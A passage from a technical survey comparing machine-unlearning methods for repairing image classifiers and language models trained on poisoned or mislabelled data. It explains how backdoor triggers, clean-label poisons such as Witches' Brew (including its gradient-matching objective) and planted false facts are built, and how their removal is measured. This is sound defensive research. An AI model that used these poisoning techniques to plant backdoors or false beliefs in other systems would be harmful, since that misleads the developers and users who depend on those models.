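The averages also make it hard to tell which parts of REM matter. When Schoepf and colleagues removed redirection and kept applying NPO during the repair step, average healing fell only from 81.2% to 77.3%, although they call redirection essential. The loss may have been much larger for triggers at low discovery rates, where relearning is the main danger, but an average over 30 combinations cannot show this.

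These averages also reflect a choice to weight each corruption by a third and each discovery rate by a tenth, which may not match the problems developers face. A company worried mainly about attackers should look at the trigger results and could reasonably prefer a method that ranks low overall.

### Smaller networks memorise less

A network with less capacity can store fewer individual wrong labels, so its H_train can be higher even before unlearning. Schoepf and colleagues compared full-size networks, half-size networks, and half-size networks trained with example-tied dropout. None of the networks in the table below underwent unlearning after training.

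The third column is an estimate. Schoepf and colleagues found that neither shrinking the network nor example-tied dropout made any real difference to triggers, so healing for triggers should stay at about 10%. If average healing over the three corruptions is h percent, the average for the two kinds of label swap is (3h − 10) / 2 percent.

| Original network | Average healing | Estimated healing for label swaps | Utility | Utility × healing |
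|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 15.2% | 18% | 90.9% | 13.8% |
| Half size | 35.3% | 48% | 89.9% | 31.7% |
| Half size, example-tied dropout | 57.0% | 80% | 88.0% | 50.1% |

With example-tied dropout, the network already gives most of the label-swapped pictures their correct labels. But its accuracy on clean test images is 2.9 points lower than the full-size network's, and the trigger still works. For someone who only needs to classify new images, it is on average the worst of the three, even though its product is more than three times the full-size network's. It may have done better on new cats and dogs, but the averages are too coarse to show this because cats and dogs make up only a fifth of the test set in one of the three tasks.

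Goel and colleagues found the same problem with CutMix and early stopping, which reduced confusion on the swapped training pictures but not on new ones. Comparing repairs across networks of different sizes can therefore be badly misleading. The unrepaired half-size network has higher average healing than a full-size network repaired with SCRUB (27.0%) or Bad Teacher (31.2%), but only because it has memorised fewer wrong labels.

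Very small networks are the extreme case. According to Schoepf and colleagues, they have no room for memorisation and practically solve the tasks with lower regularity, but lose much of their utility. Triggers survive because the network treats the link between white pixels and "airplane" as a general concept, which Schoepf and colleagues compare to the concept of a stop sign, so training that preserves general concepts preserves the trigger too.

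A trigger can be isolated during training if the poisoned images are known in advance. Schoepf and colleagues combined example-tied dropout with REM's shared path and sent every corrupted image through that path from the start. The path captured the trigger effectively. Developers would not normally know which images are poisoned before training, so this is a demonstration rather than a usable defence.

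Using ordinary example-tied dropout and then REM gave mixed results. Average healing rose from 81.2% to 83.3%, utility fell from 90.5% to 88.1%, and their product was nearly unchanged, at 73.2% against 73.4%. The extra healing came mainly from label swaps at low discovery rates.

### A different network and a different dataset

The scatter plot covers only the ResNet-9, but Schoepf and colleagues also tested the repairs on a Vision Transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They trained it on the SVHN house numbers, again with 1,000 corrupted images. REM had the highest product, 73.3%, followed by gradient ascent at 67.1%. Potion ran out of memory.

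The Vision Transformer seems to have memorised few of the swapped labels. Without any repair, the half-size version had an average healing of 59.4%. If healing for triggers was again about 10%, healing for label swaps must have averaged about 84%, close to the network's utility of 85.9%. That would leave almost nothing to repair except the trigger. REM raised average healing by 25 points, which an increase from 10% to 86% on triggers alone would fully explain.

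This also explains why the capacity result did not carry over. Schoepf and colleagues include the full-size Vision Transformer to show that their observation about capacity applies here too, but its average healing without repair was 59.3%, almost the same as at half size. A smaller network cannot reduce memorisation much if the larger one barely memorised anything. Before using H_train to compare repairs of random swaps, an evaluator should therefore check that the original network gives the swapped pictures their wrong labels.

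On Imagenette, the researchers used the same ResNet but only 100 corrupted images. REM again came first, with a product of 61.0%. SCRUB moved up to second with 54.5%, and gradient ascent dropped to last among the repair methods with 38.1%. Schoepf and colleagues attribute the narrower gaps to the smaller number of corrupted images, which leaves fewer unfound poisoned images in the retain set for the model to relearn from.

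The ranking below REM also changed when each image passed through 5% of the extra neurons instead of 20%. Potion rose to second place on CIFAR-10, with a product of 67.7%, while NPO on the Vision Transformer fell to 50.4%, no better than leaving the network alone. REM's lead looks fairly robust across these tests, but the order of the other methods does not.

For the SVHN and Imagenette comparisons, Schoepf and colleagues chose the best result for each combination of corruption and discovery rate by the product of utility and healing. Developers could not tune a method this way, because they cannot calculate H_train over the whole corrupted set. Repeating the scatter plot on Imagenette would require a lower utility cut-off for destroyed models, since even the unrepaired network has an average utility of 79.7% on that dataset.

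## Judging the repair when only some corrupted examples are known

Developers can check a repair only on the corrupted examples they have found, often without knowing the correct labels. The type of corruption and the repair method affect how well results on those examples predict the model's behaviour on the remaining corrupted examples and on new inputs.

### Found and unfound examples after retraining

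Suppose developers delete the random label swaps they have found and retrain from scratch. The new network treats the deleted pictures like unseen ones, but it memorises the swaps that nobody found all over again. Let d be the discovery rate (written α earlier), a the accuracy on unseen examples, and m the accuracy on examples whose wrong labels stay in training. Then

expected H_train = d · a + (1 − d) · m.

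With 1,000 swaps, d = 0.5, a = 0.9 and m = 0.1, the network correctly classifies 450 of the 500 found pictures but only 50 of the 500 unfound ones. Healing is therefore 90% on the forget set and 50% on the whole corrupted set. If developers had found only a tenth of the swaps, healing would still be 90% on the forget set but 18% on the whole corrupted set.

The REM experiments allow a rough check of the formula. Their unrepaired half-size networks correctly classified an estimated 48% of the label-swapped pictures, so m is about 0.48. The discovery rates averaged 0.55, so the formula predicts 71% healing for label swaps after retraining. If retraining heals triggers only when developers have found every poisoned image, average healing for triggers is 18%. The prediction for all three corruptions together is then 53%, and the measured average was 53.6%. The close agreement is partly luck,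 since a is probably below 0.9 for cats and dogs.

Developers who know the correct labels of the found examples can estimate all three quantities. The original model's accuracy on the forget set gives m, because the model trained on those wrong labels. Ordinary test accuracy gives a. If the developers found the swaps by carefully inspecting a random tenth of the training data, d is about 0.1.

Other repair methods can also change the model's answers on unfound examples, so the formula does not apply to those methods. A more general check is to leave some of the found examples in the retain set during the repair and test the model on them afterwards. With 50 examples, the standard error is at most about 7 percentage points. The check works only if the found examples are a random sample of all the corrupted ones, which Goel and colleagues (2024) assume.

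When labels are swapped between two classes, deleting the found examples also changes what the network learns about those classes. If half the labels in each class are wrong, and developers delete a share d of the wrong ones, the share of wrong labels among the remaining pictures is (1 − d) / (2 − d). That is 47% when d is 0.1, 33% when d is 0.5 and 17% when d is 0.8. Networks tend to mislabel new pictures at about the rate of wrong labels in their training data, so confusion between the two classes should fall steadily as d rises. Goel and colleagues found steady improvement in their retrained networks.

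With triggers in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, by contrast, retraining gave no improvement until developers had found over 80% of the poisoned images. At 80%, 100 of the 500 poisoned images remain, and that many were enough to plant the backdoor in the smallest version of the benchmark. So the number of poisoned images left probably matters more than the share found. If 100 is still too many, developers facing 1,000 poisoned images would have to find more than 90% of them.

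The table gives rough estimates of accuracy after retraining with half the corrupted examples found, again with m at 10%.

| Corruption | Found examples | Unfound examples | New inputs from the affected domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | 90% | 10% | about 90% |
| Two-class swaps | at most 67% | about 10% | at most 67% |
| Trigger | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |

After retraining, the network's behaviour on the forget set predicts its behaviour on new inputs well for all three corruptions, because the network has trained on neither. It predicts behaviour on the unfound label swaps poorly. With a trigger, the network relearns the rule from the unfound images and applies it to the found ones too, so a failed repair shows up on the forget set.

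Unlearning methods that work directly on the forget set can break this link. They can change the answers for those examples without changing much else, or damage the whole network in the process.

Developers could also use the found examples to search for the rest. Goel and colleagues doubt this would work in general. Results from learning theory suggest that finding the rest may be impossible when the found set is small, the data has many dimensions and the corruption is hard to detect. In one of their trigger experiments, the found set had 500 images, each described by 3,072 numbers.

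### Why SSD removes triggers but not two-class swaps

SSD does not train on the retain set, so it cannot relearn a trigger from the images nobody found. It measures a parameter's importance to a set of examples by how strongly the error on those examples reacts to small changes in the parameter. Let I_f be a parameter's average importance over the forget set and I_r its average over the retain set. SSD changes the parameter θ only if I_f > t · I_r, and then replaces it with

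min( λ · I_r / I_f, 1 ) · θ.

The threshold t controls how many parameters SSD shrinks, and λ controls how much it shrinks them.

The poisoned images left in the retain set do little to protect the trigger. Schoepf and colleagues, who built Potion on SSD, point out that averaging over the whole retain set makes the influence of these images very small. If developers have found 50 of 500 poisoned images, the other 450 make up 0.9% of the retain set. A parameter that matters only for triggered images is then about 111 times as important to the forget set as to the retain set. That difference is large enough for SSD to identify the parameter, which explains how SSD could restore accuracy on triggered test images with only 10% of the poison found. An SSD run took under two minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes for retraining.

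On two-class swaps, SSD never did better than the unrepaired network, even when the forget set contained every swapped picture. The importance ratios were much less extreme for swaps than for triggers, so Goel and colleagues concluded that the swaps affect many parameters a little. SSD cannot shrink all of those parameters without harming the network's other answers.

The amount of corruption may explain part of the contrast. On CIFAR-10, the main swap experiment corrupted 5,000 labels, ten times the number of poisoned images. When a tenth of the swaps are found, the other 4,500 make up 9% of the retain set, so even a parameter that mattered only for swapped images would have a ratio of about 11. But SSD also failed on CIFAR-100, where both experiments corrupted 500 examples, so the amount cannot be the whole explanation.

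SSD has a further disadvantage with swapped labels. When a network has linked white pixels to "airplane", shrinking parameters can break that link, and the network can then use the features it has already learned for frogs and ships. But a network trained on evenly split cat and dog labels never properly learned to distinguish the two animals, and shrinking its parameters does not give it that ability.

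### Tuning without correct labels

SSD's results depend heavily on t and λ. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations in each setting and chose among them with the equally weighted score mentioned earlier, which needs no correct labels for the forget set. With validation accuracy standing for accuracy on held-out data, it is

score = ½ · (validation accuracy) + ½ · (share of the forget set whose predicted label changed).

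Schoepf and colleagues object that this score also rewards changed answers on poisoned images that really belong to the attacker's class.

This scoring can favour a damaged network over a well-repaired one. Suppose a well-repaired CIFAR-10 network has 90% accuracy in every class. It still labels about a tenth of the poisoned images "airplane", mostly because they show airplanes, so 90% of its predictions on the forget set have changed. Its score is (90 + 90) / 2 = 90. Suppose another network never predicts "airplane" but has 90% accuracy in each of the other nine classes. Its validation accuracy is 81%, and all its predictions on the forget set have changed. Its score is (81 + 100) / 2 = 90.5, so the tuning procedure would choose it over the good repair.

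Schoepf and colleagues suspect that this caused some of SSD's large accuracy losses. The average loss on CIFAR-10 was 8.9 points, close to the 9 points expected from losing one class. On CIFAR-100, losing one class would lower accuracy by only about 0.7 points, but SSD lost 3.3, so something else must have damaged those networks.

Another objection is that the data used to check for damage may itself be corrupted. If a poisoned image in that data has not been found, it still carries the attacker's label, so a repaired model that classifies it correctly is marked wrong. The effect is small for triggers. If 1% of the validation images are poisoned, a complete repair lowers measured accuracy by about 0.9 points, while the share of changed answers rises by about 90 points.

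Two-class swaps are a bigger problem. If half the cats in the validation set are labelled "dog", a network matches about half of their labels whether it answers "cat" or "dog", so validation accuracy would barely change after a successful repair.

### Potion's stopping rule

Potion stops once the share of the forget set that gets the attacker's label has fallen to 20% of its original value, without considering validation accuracy. Schoepf and colleagues assume that serious damage to the rest of the network begins only after the model has unlearned the trigger, so stopping soon enough should prevent it. Potion's measure of parameter importance also produces fewer extreme ratios, which makes it less likely to shrink the wrong parameters.

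They ran SSD with both tuning rules, which separates the effect of the rule from the effect of the new importance measure. The table gives averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three amounts of poison, and discovery rates from 10% to 100%. Healing here is accuracy on triggered test images, as a percentage of the accuracy of a network retrained without any poison.

| Repair | Healing on the test set | Change in utility (points) |
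|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 0.0 |
| Retraining without the found poison | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| SSD, equal weighting | 83.4% | −5.7 |
| SSD, Potion's stopping rule | 87.5% | −3.8 |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 |

Changing only the rule improved both healing and utility, including when the forget set held all the poison. In that case, SSD's healing rose from 85.9% to 92.0%. Unfound poison therefore cannot be the only problem with equal weighting. The images that already belonged to the attacker's class are another likely cause.

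Potion's healing depended little on the discovery rate. It averaged 94.5% with all the poison found, hardly more than the overall average. Even with a single poisoned image as the forget set, it reached 68%, although results varied widely.

The single-image experiment also shows that a repair can look complete on the forget set when it is not. Potion stops as soon as the network no longer gives that one image the attacker's label, but at that point healing on triggered test images was still well short of complete on average. Larger steps, which tend to overshoot the stopping point, raised healing to 81%. This suggests that the network's answer for one image often changes before the trigger has stopped working on others. If the one image really shows an airplane, the attacker's label is correct for it, so Potion can stop only once the network misclassifies it.

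Some triggers also need more examples. With one example, Potion raised healing only from 14% to 24% when the trigger was a faint wave across the image, and no method made progress when the trigger moved between corners.

A network can also satisfy the stopping rule while classifying images about as poorly as guessing would. Mozafari and colleagues ran Potion on networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, using new images with the trigger in place of the forget set. The attack success rate fell to 0.5%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 10.5%, which is about chance level. They had required an attack success rate below 1%, which is much stricter than Potion's usual limit, so this is not a fair test of the original rule.

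The rule is even less suitable for label swaps, which Schoepf and colleagues left out of the Potion experiments. If the network has memorised the wrong labels one by one, making it forget 80% of the found ones can require many changes to the parameters. Those changes can do a lot of damage before the rule stops them, and they need not affect the unfound swaps. This probably explains why Potion damaged networks so badly on label swaps in the REM experiments.

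### When there are only two labels

PCam's tissue scans have only two labels, so a network that stops predicting the wrong label must predict the right one. SCRUB did well on PCam even when developers had missed much of the poisoned data, and SSD again worked when they had found only a small fraction of it. Retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher did poorly until developers had found most of it.

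The share of changed answers therefore measures healing directly on PCam, but only for scans with wrong labels. If a scan already belonged to the attacker's class, a changed answer is always an error. Suppose this were true of half of 1,000 poisoned scans. A perfect repair would change 500 answers. A repair that changed all 1,000 would score highest on changed answers but heal only 50% of the scans. Potion's 20% limit would also be too strict, because half the scans should keep the attacker's label.

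Developers could allow for this by estimating how common the attacker's class is in clean data and setting the limit above that share.

### Repair without the forget set

For privacy reasons, an organisation may have to delete the found examples before it repairs the model. It then cannot check the model's answers on them either. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* introduces a method for this situation, called RELOAD, which relies on a gradient saved at the end of training. The gradient over all the training data is the sum of the gradients over the forget set and the retain set, so

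gradient on the forget set = saved gradient − gradient on the retain set.

RELOAD takes one step that makes the model fit the deleted examples worse. It then resets the parameters that seem to hold the most information about those examples and trains the model on the retain set until it converges.

The main corrective test used CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images. RELOAD reached high corrected accuracy even when only 10 of them had been identified, while other methods often did poorly when few had been. On poisoned CIFAR-100 images, Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD but needed much more computation.

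These results are hard to compare with the earlier benchmark because "corrected accuracy" is defined differently. Goel and colleagues measured it on unseen images, while the RELOAD paper defines it as accuracy on the corrupted training data, so it corresponds to H_train. For triggers, this should still be a reasonable guide to new images. But RELOAD's last step trains on the 90 poisoned images that were not identified, and the network could relearn the trigger from them, so a test on new triggered images would make the result more convincing.

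For label errors, the paper gives the ideal corrected accuracy as 90%, the share of examples with unflipped labels. That makes sense only if accuracy is measured against the dataset's labels, including the wrong ones. A higher score is therefore not always better, since a model that scored 100% would have memorised the errors.

### Repair without any training data

Mozafari and colleagues go further and assume that developers have no training data at all, only a suspicion about what kind of corruption it contained. Their method, CUTS, starts from a small set of other images that developers corrupt in the same way, by adding the suspected trigger or assigning random labels. It then works as follows:

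1. Train the corrupted model briefly on these images, which makes the corruption worse.
2. Subtract the old parameters from the new ones to get a direction of change, τ.
3. Move the original parameters the opposite way: θ_repaired = θ_corrupted − s · τ.

CUTS again has to choose the step size s using a substitute signal. For triggers, it limits the damage by using the smallest s that brings the attack success rate on the new images down to 1%.

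Mozafari and colleagues scored trigger repairs by multiplying clean test accuracy by the share of triggered images not classified under the attacker's label. On CLIP, a large pre-trained image network, CUTS averaged 90.3, compared with 54.5 for Potion and 94.5 for a network trained only on the clean data. Like any score based on attack success, this one could overstate how well a repair worked.

With random swaps, the model never memorised wrong labels for the new images, so there are no memorised errors on them to track as they disappear. CUTS instead chooses the s for which images close together in the network's internal representation most often get the same label. Giving every image the same label would produce perfect agreement, so the score includes a penalty for using too few classes. But the score does not depend on which group gets which name, so a network that labelled every cat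 "dog" and every dog "cat" would score as well as one that labelled them all correctly.

How well CUTS works depends on the network. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly swapped, it raised CLIP's test accuracy from 76.2% to 95.5%, closing 87% of the gap to a network trained only on the correctly labelled pictures. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 65.8%, closing 21% of the gap. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training, which seems to keep the effects of clean and corrupted data more separate in the parameters.

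They also tried CUTS on Clothing1M, a large dataset with real labelling errors whose pattern they treated as unknown. Using 1,000 validation images with random labels, CUTS raised test accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%. Fine-tuning on clean labels instead raised it to 71.6%, so developers who can label a thousand images correctly may do better with the simpler method. All these label-noise results are accuracies on clean test images. They directly measure the benefit for new images, but a model could achieve them while still misclassifying many of its mislabelled training images.

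## Poisons whose labels are correct: the training-set check has nothing to detect

Every corruption so far gave wrong labels to at least some training examples, and the model learned to reproduce those labels. An attacker can also do harm by altering the pictures while leaving every label correct, which is called clean-label poisoning. A model trained on such data usually classifies the altered pictures correctly before any repair, so H_train is already high and cannot be used to tell whether a repair worked.

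### How correctly labelled pictures can cause a wrong answer

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that later work on unlearning has used as a hard test. The attacker chooses one picture that will not be in the training set, for example a photograph of an otter, and wants the trained model to classify it as a labrador. The attacker could add the otter to the training set with the label "labrador", but a human reviewer could spot the wrong label. Instead, the attacker tries to make correctly labelled pictures of labradors move the model's parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled otter would.

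To do this, the attacker takes a network trained on clean data and computes the gradient that the mislabelled otter would produce. The next step is to take a small set of labrador pictures and adjust their pixels, within a fixed limit, to minimise

1 − cos( ∇L(otter, "labrador"), Σ ∇L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, "labrador") ).

Here L is the loss (the error that training reduces), Δᵢ is the alteration to picture xᵢ, and cos is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. When the result is close to zero, the gradients point in nearly the same direction. Anyone who trains the network on the altered labradors then also unknowingly trains it to call the otter a labrador.

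Attackers typically change each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels, so the labradors still look like labradors. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues fooled a ResNet-34 with changes of less than 8 levels per pixel to 0.1% of the training pictures. The attack does not noticeably lower training or validation accuracy, so the model seems to work until it is tested on the otter picture.

### Why H_train can fall when the repair succeeds

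Here the corrupted set is the altered labrador pictures, and the affected domain is a single picture. A network that fits its training data gives nearly all the altered pictures their correct label, so H_train is close to 100% before any repair. If developers retrain without those pictures, the new network has not seen them and classifies perhaps 90% of them correctly. A complete repair therefore lowers H_train by about ten points, and ranking models by H_train would put the unrepaired one first.

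Utility doesn't reveal the damage either, because one extra error in a test set of 10,000 pictures lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The damage appears only in the model's prediction for the otter picture. For any one model, H_test is either 0% or 100%, so researchers have to repeat the attack with many chosen pictures to compare repair methods.

Tuning rules that don't need correct labels would make the model worse. Counting changed answers on the forget set gives a method a higher score for misclassifying labradors. Under its usual stopping rule, Potion would keep weakening parameters until the model misclassified four fifths of the altered labradors.

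Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, reject performance on the forget set as a test of unlearning in general, because a retrained model's score on it depends on which examples the set contains. For example, if the forget set is an entire class, the retrained model should fail on it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make a related point about language models, which can gain abilities from training data that extend well beyond the original examples.

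Clean-label poisoning also shows that regularity is not enough to make H_train a good proxy for H_test. The altered labradors are regular in that they all help teach the network the same thing. With a trigger, H_train and H_test both depended on how often the learned link was still active. Witches' Brew, however, promotes an answer that is already correct for every altered training picture, so H_train stays the same whether or not the attack works. H_train is a good proxy only if the corruption also changes the labels that the model gives to the corrupted training examples.

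### Eight methods against targeted and indiscriminate poisons

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether unlearning can undo poisoning when developers have found every poisoned example. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and allowed each repair method up to 10% of that computation. The eight methods were:

- fine-tuning on the retain set, with or without random noise added to each step
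- continuing to train only the last three layers, or retraining those layers from scratch
- gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SSD

They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Their targeted attack on the model flipped the labels of reviews containing the word "Disney", which makes it a trigger attack with wrong labels.

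The targeted attack on images was Witches' Brew, with 750 altered pictures, or 1.5% of the training set. None of the eight unlearning methods reliably removed the attack. Fine-tuning and the two methods that change only the last layers kept test accuracy high but did little or nothing to stop the network from misclassifying the pictures the attack targeted. Gradient ascent helped somewhat but lowered test accuracy by well over 10 points, which is unsurprising because it trains the network to do worse on correctly labelled pictures.

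Even without a repair, the attack failed on about 71% of the 100 pictures that Pawelczyk and colleagues chose, so only the remaining cases can be used to evaluate unlearning.

An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy on all inputs. The attacker finds parameters with which the network performs badly, then alters some training pictures so that, at those parameters, their gradients cancel those of the clean data. The combined gradient there is zero, so it does not move training away from those parameters. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on the size of the alterations, and acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. The lack of a limit also makes H_train hard to interpret, because a heavily altered picture may no longer look like its label.

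Here the affected domain is all inputs, so H_test is ordinary test accuracy. The table shows this accuracy, in per cent, after ten epochs of repair.

| Repair | 750 poisons | 1,000 poisons | 1,250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 87.7 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
| SCRUB | 85.5 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Last three layers, continued training | 71.2 | 72.7 | 63.8 |
| Last three layers, from scratch | 49.9 | 50.7 | 43.3 |
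| NegGrad+ or gradient ascent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Retraining the whole network | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 |

The paper's title is too strong for these results. Fine-tuning closed 80% to 87% of the gap to the retrained network. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely failed against this attack, but by their own figures it closed 50% to 74% of the gap. The other methods made the network worse.

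### The Gaussian test, step by step

The third kind of poison does no harm that anyone has to repair. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed it to reveal whether a model still carries traces of particular training examples:

1. Choose some training examples at random, again 750 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment.
2. Add random noise ξ to each one, drawing every number in ξ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. Leave the label alone and save the noise.
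3. Train the network on the whole set, then run the unlearning method with the noisy examples as the forget set.
4. For each noisy example, take the original picture without the noise and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It shows which small changes to the picture would increase the network's error.
5. Compute I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖), which measures how far the noise points in the direction of the gradient.

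If the noise has never influenced the network, g and ξ are independent. Each example's score, which is the projection of ξ onto the direction of g divided by ε, should then follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score of the 750 examples should be within about 1/√750, or 0.037, of zero.

In one experiment, the average was −0.346 before unlearning, more than nine standard errors from zero. After noisy fine-tuning it was −0.234, still more than six standard errors from zero. Fresh noise that the network had never trained on gave an average of 0.013, about what chance would produce.

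Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the expected shift as positive, but a negative one makes sense because the network trained on the noisy picture, so its loss should fall as we move from the original picture towards the noisy one. The shift's distance from zero is what matters.

The trace is very faint in any single picture. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a gradient pointing exactly along the noise would score about √3,072, or 55, so an average of 0.346 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.006. The test detects the trace because the evaluator knows which direction to check in each picture and can average over hundreds of pictures. Larger inputs make the test more sensitive, though with diminishing returns.

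Accuracy cannot reveal this trace because it measures only whether the network's answers are correct, and a slight tilt in the loss around a picture almost never changes the answer. The network still gives the correct labels for the noisy training pictures. It also learns no false rule from the noise that could cause errors on test pictures, because the noise differs from picture to picture and is unrelated to the class.

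Pawelczyk and colleagues compared methods by setting a threshold on I that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise, then measuring the share of the training noise it flags. If no trace of the training noise remains in the model, that share should also be 1%.

| Repair, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Training noise flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| Last three layers, continued training | 90.2% | 2.7% |
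| Last three layers, from scratch | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| Ideal result (accuracy after retraining) | 89.9% | 1.0% |

Fine-tuning did not reduce the trace at all, even though it looks like a perfect repair when judged by test accuracy. Noisy fine-tuning removed most of the excess but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Most of the methods had appeared to work when tested with a standard membership inference attack, which uses the loss to guess whether an example was in the training set.

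The test was weaker on GPT-2, where the researchers added the noise to the lists of numbers that represent words. With 1.5% of the reviews altered and a threshold that flagged 10% of fresh noise, the test flagged only 11.9% of the training noise before any repair, which leaves little room to tell a good method from a bad one.

A leftover trace counts as a failure in privacy work but matters much less for repair, because this noise causes no wrong answers. Such traces also occur without poisoning. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned models recognise slightly altered copies of forgotten examples more often than retrained models do, even when all the training data was clean.

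The Gaussian test also requires someone to add the noise before training and record it, so developers cannot use it to look for an attacker's alterations, which they never saw. They can use it to choose an unlearning method in advance. The test takes about half a minute of computation for a ResNet-18, plus the training run.

### Why training on clean data may not be enough

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that poisons move the parameters further than ordinary examples do, so a repair with a limited budget cannot move them all the way back. To test this, they trained a linear classifier on features from a ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned examples shifted its parameters much more than removing 384 random clean ones.

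Their second explanation is that poisons move the parameters in directions that clean examples barely affect. Further training on clean data would then do little to reverse the shift. They found this pattern in a linear regression on artificial data, where the clean gradients were nearly perpendicular to the needed correction.

This could explain why fine-tuning left the targeted attack in place. However, the regression experiment used indiscriminate poisons, and fine-tuning undid most of the damage from such poisons on CIFAR-10. The result for linear models evidently does not carry over directly to deep networks.

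A limited compute budget may explain some of the failures. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) counted the epochs of fine-tuning needed to come within 5% of a retrained model on three measures, including the Gaussian test. They used ResNet-18 networks and forget sets of 1,000 examples. Examples that had produced large gradients during training took longer to unlearn. They also proved that, for a noisy form of training, the number of steps sufficient to unlearn one example grows only logarithmically with a bound on its influence.

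Their results suggest that fine-tuning can work if it runs long enough. But they did not test Witches' Brew, and in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, ten epochs of plain fine-tuning had not begun to remove the Gaussian trace. The fine-tuning settings probably matter as well as the length.

### A small part of the poison can carry the attack

The discovery rate can be a poor guide to whether a repair will succeed, because some poisoned pictures matter far more than others. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one misclassified test picture and searches for the training examples responsible. It uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much each training example contributed to a prediction.

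Influence estimates alone often picked out the wrong examples, so the researchers measured how each training example's influence changed when they gave the test picture a random label and blurred or rotated it. The influence of poisoned examples dropped consistently, while that of clean examples showed no clear trend. After repeating this with several alterations, the researchers flagged the examples whose influence had dropped sharply nearly every time.

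They tested the method on Witches' Brew, with 500 altered pictures in CIFAR-10 and 125 in CIFAR-100. They removed the flagged pictures and retrained a ResNet-18. For comparison, they also retrained it after removing only the poisoned pictures that the method had missed.

| Dataset | Removed before retraining | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Flagged pictures, with 19.4% of the poison | 0% | 91.0% |
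| CIFAR-10 | The other 80.6% of the poison | 100% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Flagged pictures, with 62.4% of the poison | 0% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | The other 37.6% of the poison | 100% | 72.8% |

On CIFAR-10, removing about 97 of the poisoned pictures stopped the attack, while removing the other 403 made no difference. By contrast, retraining removed the white-pixel trigger only after developers had found more than 80% of the poison. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the altered pictures make the attack work, and that it is easier to undo than Pawelczyk and colleagues had suggested.

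The comparison is flawed because the first retraining also left out roughly 2,800 clean pictures, whereas the second left out none. Only 3.3% of the flagged CIFAR-10 pictures were poisoned. The method had selected the clean ones for their apparent influence on the misclassified picture, so removing them may have helped. Retraining with only the 97 poisoned pictures removed would show whether it did. The success rates also seem to come from very few cases, since each attack aims at one picture and the researchers averaged over three random seeds.

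Retraining works in both papers, but they differ on repairs that need less computation. Li and colleagues found that continuing to train on the remaining data removed poisons about as well as full retraining, whereas in the earlier experiments it failed against Witches' Brew. Li and colleagues used fewer poisoned pictures and also removed thousands of clean ones, and either difference might explain the result. SCRUB and SSD also removed the poisons, but reduced accuracy because so much of the forget set was clean.

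Li and colleagues also tried starting the search from a known poisoned training picture instead of the misclassified test picture. On CIFAR-100, this found 84% of the poisoned pictures and stopped the attack, but on CIFAR-10 it found only 8.4%, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. Each poisoned picture contributes to the error on the chosen test picture but may have little influence on the other poisoned pictures, so a search that starts from one can miss the others.

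Developers who have the misclassified picture can at least run the repaired model on it. But this checks only one picture, and the model could pass by memorising that picture's correct label. If the attacker also targeted other pictures, neither this check nor accuracy on the training set would reveal them.

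## Corrupted text in language models: forgetting the false text and recovering the true answer

An image classifier makes the same kind of error, a wrong label, on training and test pictures. A language model writes text, so developers have more to check after training one on false documents. They can test whether it still reproduces the documents, which resembles the training-set check, or ask it about subjects the documents never mentioned, which resembles the test-set check. They can also ask new questions about the falsified facts, which falls between the two.

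### Planting false facts and removing them

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, built a benchmark on new questions about falsified facts. They took 1,051 facts about 50 well-known people from the Wikidata database, such as birthplaces and occupations, and kept 100 of them for tuning. The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the clean model, Llama-3 8B, about each fact, after showing it five answered questions of the same type about other people. The model answers three times, and a second model, GPT-3.5, judges whether most of the answers are acceptable.
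2. Replace the facts with plausible false ones, and have GPT-4 write 3,000 passages with five false facts about one person in each. Every false fact appears about 60 times.
3. Continue training the clean model on these passages, then ask the questions again.
4. Give an unlearning method all the passages as its forget set, then ask once more.

In most versions, the passages also contain true statements about unrelated subjects, with k true statements for every false one. The retain set is ordinary web text chosen without regard to the 50 people. The methods receive no correct facts about these people, so any true answer the model recovers must come mainly from its earlier training.

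Rezaei and colleagues compared gradient ascent and NPO, which were also used in the image experiments, with a method they call KL. KL pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from the corrupted model's predictions, in any direction. The clean model answered 65.8% of the questions correctly, so a full repair should reach that level. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

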